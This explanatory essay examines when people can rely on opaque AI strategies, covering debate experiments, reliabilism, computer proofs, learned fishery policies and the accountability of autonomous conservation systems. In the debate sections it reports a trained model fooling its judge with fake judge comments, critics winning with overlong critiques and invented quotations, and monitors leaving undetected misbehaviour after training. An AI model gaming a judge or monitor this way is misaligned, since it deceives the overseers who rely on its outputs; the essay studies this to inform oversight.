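In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for flaws. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer is usually in the position of a judge in consultancy. It adds that in earlier experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate.

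In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. The table shows the share who chose correctly before and after reading the arguments.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
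| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate corrected more people than it misled, but their final accuracy was not clearly better than chance. The percentages for people are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would give 46 right answers on average (50%), with a standard deviation of about 5. Groups of people did better when they combined their answers by weighted voting, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

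Persuasive tricks can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon or logical fallacies, make them longer, or anchor readers on an early impression. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study used only four stories and was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, which probably made the effect larger, but a system trained to win debates would also select tricks that work.

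Debate seems to help most when the judge can check a specific claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it on programming problems and visual puzzles. One system proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it. With only five pairings, these conditions are a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

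Developers can also use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model argued alone, it learned to fool the judge, often by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic was trained alongside it, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the solo model's peak.

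The critic could fool the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, even though many of the solutions were correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. A reply from the first model partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

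These results are encouraging for code and mathematics, where a critic can point to an input that makes a program fail or a step in a proof that doesn't follow. A critic who says that a fishing plan will damage a lake in 20 years gives the judge much less to check.

### When limits are worth their cost

The case for limits is strongest when a failure would be permanent. Suppose an opaque plan has a 90% chance of gaining 20 points over current practice and a 10% chance of failing. If a failure loses 50 points before the manager switches back, the plan gains 13 points on average. If a failure loses 500 points because the fish never recover, the plan loses 32 points on average, even though its chance of success is the same.

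Limits can also prevent harm that nobody thought to look for. Monitoring is less reliable in such cases, especially if developers train a system to avoid triggering the monitor. That training may leave only the bad behaviour that the monitor misses, which Farquhar and colleagues compare to a weak antibiotic leaving the resistant bacteria alive.

The first argument against limits is that they would exclude good strategies. They could also slow people's own learning. Go professionals, for example, would have learned much less from programs that needed a professional's approval for each move.

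A plan that people understand can still be unsafe. Removing the cats from Macquarie Island probably helped the rabbits to multiply, but an overseer with the same information as the island's managers might well have approved every step of the plan.

Limiting AI systems to strategies that people can evaluate makes little sense for games, or for mathematical problems where people can check the answer directly. Restricting a search for proofs to familiar ideas would lose discoveries without making the proofs more certain. Letting a system search freely within fixed temperature and pressure limits is reasonable in a data centre, where operators can quickly reverse a bad decision.

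Limits are much more attractive for a fishery or a gene drive, where the objective leaves things out and mistakes may be permanent. They could apply only to strategies that people put into practice, so researchers could still let a program search freely in a simulator and treat its strategies as proposals to study. The learned walleye policy would probably be allowed, because an overseer who knows why waiting helps can endorse each year of closure. If nobody could explain why the closures helped, the limit would rule the policy out, even if it did just as well in the simulator.

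## Is it reasonable to rely on a strategy that nobody understands?

If test results alone can justify relying on a strategy, rejecting it because nobody can explain it would be a mistake. Philosophers have debated a similar question since the late 1970s, after two mathematicians used a computer to prove a theorem and nobody could check the whole proof by hand.

### A proof too long to read

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. To prove it, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They listed 1,834 arrangements of regions, and this map would have to contain at least one of them. In more than a month of calculation, a computer showed that it couldn't contain any, so no map needs five colours. Appel and Haken accepted that nobody could check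 the proof without a computer.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed the nature of mathematics. As Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, mathematicians had expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it and check it. Nobody could do that with this proof, so belief in the theorem also depended on computers working properly, which people know only from experience. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians did know the theorem, but in the way that scientists know the result of an experiment.

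Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it, because a proof is still a proof even if it is too long for someone to follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought nothing had changed, because calculation had always involved some trust in whoever or whatever did it.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) defend another reply, Tyler Burge's comparison of the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a minor result this morning can use it without first testing their memory. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, unless they had reason to doubt it, because it carried out steps they had specified and understood. He did not think this applied to a mathematical genius whose reasoning nobody could follow. If the genius had always been right, people would have good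 grounds for believing the next claim, but Duede and Davey do not count such a belief as mathematical knowledge.

An AI model that nobody can follow is in the same position as the genius. Duede and Davey propose running its proof through a checking program that people understand. People can then know that a theorem is true even if they understand neither the AI model nor the proof. In 2024 this was hypothetical, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean checked in November 2026 comes close to it. Duede and Davey leave open whether a similar checker could work in other sciences. The nearest equivalent for a fishery is a simulator, but it relies on estimates of how fish breed and die, whereas a proof checker relies on axioms.

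For someone deciding whether to use a result, much of this dispute is about terminology. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem. Dag Prawitz agreed with him that the evidence was partly empirical, and added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

The mathematician William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, thought that the controversy had little to do with doubt, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Secco and Pereira help to explain what was missing with a distinction from the philosopher Bassler between checking every step of a proof and seeing why the steps together are enough. Similarly, a manager could follow each year's instructions for a lake without seeing why they add up to a good plan.

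### Opacity and reliability

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if no human could ever know all of this. Durán and Formanek note in *Grounds for trust* (2018) that most scientific computing is essentially opaque because it involves far more steps than anyone could follow. If people could believe only what they had checked step by step, they could not rely on weather forecasts.

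A trained neural network is opaque in a further way, because its developers know how they trained it but usually don't know what rule it learned. The programmers of a weather model at least know which equations it solves, even though they can't follow every step.

Durán and Formanek's answer is *computational reliabilism*. It builds on Alvin Goldman's theory that people have good reason to hold a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck. The customer does not need to know how the machine works. Likewise, researchers can believe a simulation's results if it usually gives trustworthy ones. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for this:

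- **Verification and validation:** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness:** Researchers look for results that stay the same across models with different assumptions.
- **History:** Methods build up a record of success and failure.
- **Expert knowledge:** Specialists judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

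Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One modeled individual people, and the other modeled whole populations linked by travel. They gave similar peak times, but the second predicted 5–10% more infections. This gave researchers more reason to trust the predicted timing than the predicted size.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns that accuracy is only part of reliability. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people who were wanted for crimes or had been convicted from people with no convictions. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, so the original result was probably not due to memorising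 the photos. Durán argues that they still had no good reason to believe that anyone was a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any accepted science of crime.

A strategy can have the same problem if existing science can't explain why it scores well. The score may still be right, but people should look harder for an error. The learned walleye policy is easier to trust because biologists already know why leaving young fish to grow can produce more trophy fish.

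### When a strategy leaves its record behind

Goldman's customer orders the same drink from the espresso machine every day, but relying on a strategy that no human would have conceived can mean trusting an AI in a situation unlike those where it has proved reliable. Durán and Formanek say that a process which is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, and they accept that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one. Their theory includes no standard for how similar a new plan has to be.

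A model's past accuracy can stop being a reliable guide once people act on its predictions. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that estimated which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which matched the data only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the estimates to decide who could go home, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that made their estimates correct.

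Durán has a partial reply. He defines reliability as a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet happened, so a past record is only one kind of evidence for it. But relying on a new plan still requires evidence about untried cases. Verification helps if testers have checked the program under the extreme conditions that the plan might create. Validation is possible only where measurements exist. Comparing models helps if they make different assumptions about whatever the plan would change.

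The remaining source of evidence is expert judgment. Durán and Formanek consider it fairly weak evidence on its own, but give it a larger role in fields like climate science, where data are scarce. Ecosystem management often lacks data too. But experts' intuitions are least useful for a plan unlike anything they have seen.

People could instead keep a separate record of how a system's unusual proposals turn out. Suppose a program has proposed five unusual plans for different lakes, and all five worked. At 95% confidence, its success rate with such plans could be as low as 55%. A Go program can collect thousands of results in a day, but if each lake plan takes ten years to judge, an agency may never collect many more than five.

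Developers may also change the system in the meantime, so that its record describes an earlier version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), on updates to medical AI systems, concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet settle whether to believe the doctor or the system when they disagree.

A system's track record may not carry over to a new place either. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the best judgment of local doctors. This is a warning sign, but agreement with experts is a poor test of a system whose recommendations might be better than theirs, because a good strategy that no expert would have chosen would fail the test.

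### Testing the idea instead of the machine

People can avoid much of this problem by using an opaque system to generate ideas and testing them separately. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) gives an example from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They used the three measurements that contributed most to its predictions to guess a formula. After finding knots that violated the formula, they revised it and proved the new version without relying on the network.

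Duede's other example is a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the best existing theory. Researchers then found three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, which gave them a way to improve the theory. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using a formula with only two adjustable numbers, so forecasters did not need the network.

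Duede accepts that opacity matters again when people treat the output itself as a finding, or base a high-stakes decision on it. Biologists can test, without using the network, the walleye policy's idea of closing a lake while young fish grow. But if managers run the network every year and adopt whatever limit it gives, they are relying on the output itself.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that careful testing can justify relying on an opaque system's output too, at least in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled doctors. For a long time, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much of the breast as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London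 concludes that when people know little about causes, careful tests matter more than explanations, and that doctors should use an opaque system only for the tasks researchers have tested it on.

This is a good argument against always requiring an explanation, but it gives less support to an untried plan for an ecosystem. Lithium is a single substance that doctors have given to a great many patients. A learned policy can call for an action it has never taken before, and its average result in a trial is weak evidence of how that action will turn out.

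Some philosophers argue that a less accurate medical AI system may lead to better care if doctors and patients can interpret its advice. Blackman reviewed this debate in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

### Discoveries that institutions cannot absorb

A reliable discovery is still useless if nobody can put it into practice. Asimov Press's *The Legibility Problem* (2026) warns that AI systems may produce findings that do not fit human concepts, and far more of them than laboratories, clinics and regulators can handle. Chess players can accept a move they don't understand because the engine is clearly stronger than they are, but a new drug or fishing policy has to get through institutions before it can be used.

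The number of plans could be a serious problem by itself. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 plans a year, of which 50 are good, and an agency can test ten. If it picks them at random, it will find a good plan about once every two years. Now suppose a quick screening test keeps 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 45 good plans and 95 bad ones, so the agency would find about three good plans a year with its ten tests and leave about 47 unused.

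The essay goes too far, however, when it says that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. It gives a counterexample itself, the diabetes drug metformin, which people have taken for more than 70 years although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. The essay points out that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, but doctors needed those experiments to learn the right dose, which patients the drug helps and its side effects. A fisheries agency needs similar information about a new policy, such as where researchers have tested it and which results should make managers stop using it.

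The essay also proposes new places to store AI-generated findings, as well as separate AI systems that would explain them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had similar help, though they learned from examples without an explanation. Explanatory systems could help an agency choose which plans to test, but the agency would still need to test them.

### The wildness creator

The "wildness creator" would be opaque by design, whereas in most of these cases opacity is an unwelcome side effect. Laura Martin, Erle Ellis and the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell described this imaginary AI in 2017. It would use sensors and machines to run a wild place while "countering all forms of human influence", as Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy* quotes them. It would remove pollution and litter, cancel out noise and block artificial light. According to the summary in Zona-M's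 *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020), it would learn its own methods, which would in time become "unrecognizable and incomprehensible to human beings". It would also hide its work from visitors, so that the place seemed untouched.

Cantrell, Martin and Ellis were responding to the problem that protecting a place from human influence usually takes more and more management, which is itself a human influence. They hoped the thought experiment would encourage conservationists to give other species more autonomy.

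People would have to decide what such a system should achieve before they could judge whether it is reliable. *Designing Autonomy* compares it with a driverless car, which has a destination and has to obey the rules of the road. A wildness creator could protect rare species, keep common ones abundant or preserve a particular mix, and these goals can conflict. People would also have to decide whether the system could kill members of a species that began to crowd out the others. Plants and animals might also evolve in response to the system, and even come to manipulate it, so good results in its early decades might not last.

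Hiding the system's work would make the system even harder to judge. Suppose the herons disappear from a marsh. Without a record of what the system did, nobody could tell whether disease killed them, the system drove them out on purpose, or the system made a mistake. Reliabilism allows people to trust a process they cannot follow, but they still need a way to count its failures.

Galaz and Mouazen (2017), in *"New Wilderness" Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, replied that people need to be able to see how such systems work. According to Inhabiting the Anthropocene, they also argued that choosing between conservation goals is a question of values. Publishing all the numbers inside the network would achieve little, because people can inspect every one of them without learning what rule the network follows. Publishing the system's objective and a log of everything it does would be more useful.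 Nobody would have to explain the network, and visitors who wanted to experience the place as wild could ignore the log.

Ellis, Cantrell and Martin, who proposed the original idea, replied in their own letter, *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness* (2017). As the title implies, transparency and control are separate. People might be able to read every entry in the log but have no way to stop the system, or have an off switch but no information about when to use it.

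Marco Fioretti, who writes Zona-M, objects that a wildness creator would let people pollute as much as they liked without facing the consequences. This worry is fair, but it would apply equally to a human cleaning crew. He also demands that people keep direct control of such technology and responsibility for it, which is a better argument against an opaque system.

### Who chooses the objective?

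In *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) ask who chooses the states, actions and rewards when a program learns an environmental policy. Two of them, Marcus Lapeyrolerie and Carl Boettiger, also worked on the learned fishing policies. The rules of chess determine all three, but in a fishery someone has to choose them. The state might include only the size of one fish stock, or also its predators and the people who depend on it. The actions might be annual quotas, or might include closing particular areas for part of the year. If closures aren't among the actions, the program can't recommend one, even if a closure would work well.

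The choice of reward also affects who benefits. Suppose one plan for a bay lets trawlers land 100 tonnes of fish a year and leaves nothing for small village boats. Another gives the trawlers 70 tonnes and the village boats 20. A program that maximises the total catch will choose the first plan, by 100 to 90. If each tonne landed by a village boat counts double, it will choose the second, by 110 to 100.

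The program is equally reliable in both cases, and no test can show which reward is right, because the disagreement is about who should get the fish. If the villagers had no say in choosing the reward, a perfect record of high scores would not answer their complaint, which is about *legitimacy*. Legitimacy depends on who had the right to decide and whether the people affected had a fair say.

Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that human managers also make choices that favour some people over others. They worry that reinforcement learning gives some of the power to make these choices to the companies that build the tools. Elected officials may still make the final decision, but only among options that a company has defined.

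Chapman and colleagues also think that opacity makes such choices harder to question. The difficulty probably depends more on access to the simulator and training code than on understanding the network. Anyone with that access can change the reward and see how the recommended plan changes. Chapman and colleagues recommend open data and software, and records of how developers trained and adjusted a system. They also want developers to consult local communities when defining the problem. They warn that training can be too expensive for many groups, though the walleye policies were quick to train.

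### Who answers if the fish disappear?

A fair decision can still turn out badly, and Chapman and colleagues ask who would be responsible if a fish stock collapsed because managers had followed a learned policy. To win a negligence case against the developer, the people harmed would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. The developer could reply that nobody could have predicted what the policy would do, because it came from the program's interaction with its environment. If courts accepted this argument, developers would have a reason to prefer systems that nobody understands.

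A court might instead decide that using such an unpredictable system was itself a foreseeable risk. But Chapman and colleagues point out that the law is often unclear about who is responsible for environmental damage, even when people made all the decisions. They recommend working with experts in environmental law to clarify who is accountable.

An agency could assign much of the responsibility for a policy before adopting it. For example, the developer could be responsible for reporting test results accurately, and the agency for choosing the objective and watching for signs of trouble. A named official would need to answer for the policy and have the power to stop it, since without that power they would only be there to take the blame.

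Good evidence that a strategy is reliable does not remove the need to answer to the people it harms. Suppose a policy has a 2% chance of destroying a fishery, and every alternative is riskier. A fisheries agency may be right to adopt it. If the fish then disappear, the people who lose their living are still owed an explanation and perhaps compensation, even though nobody made a mistake.
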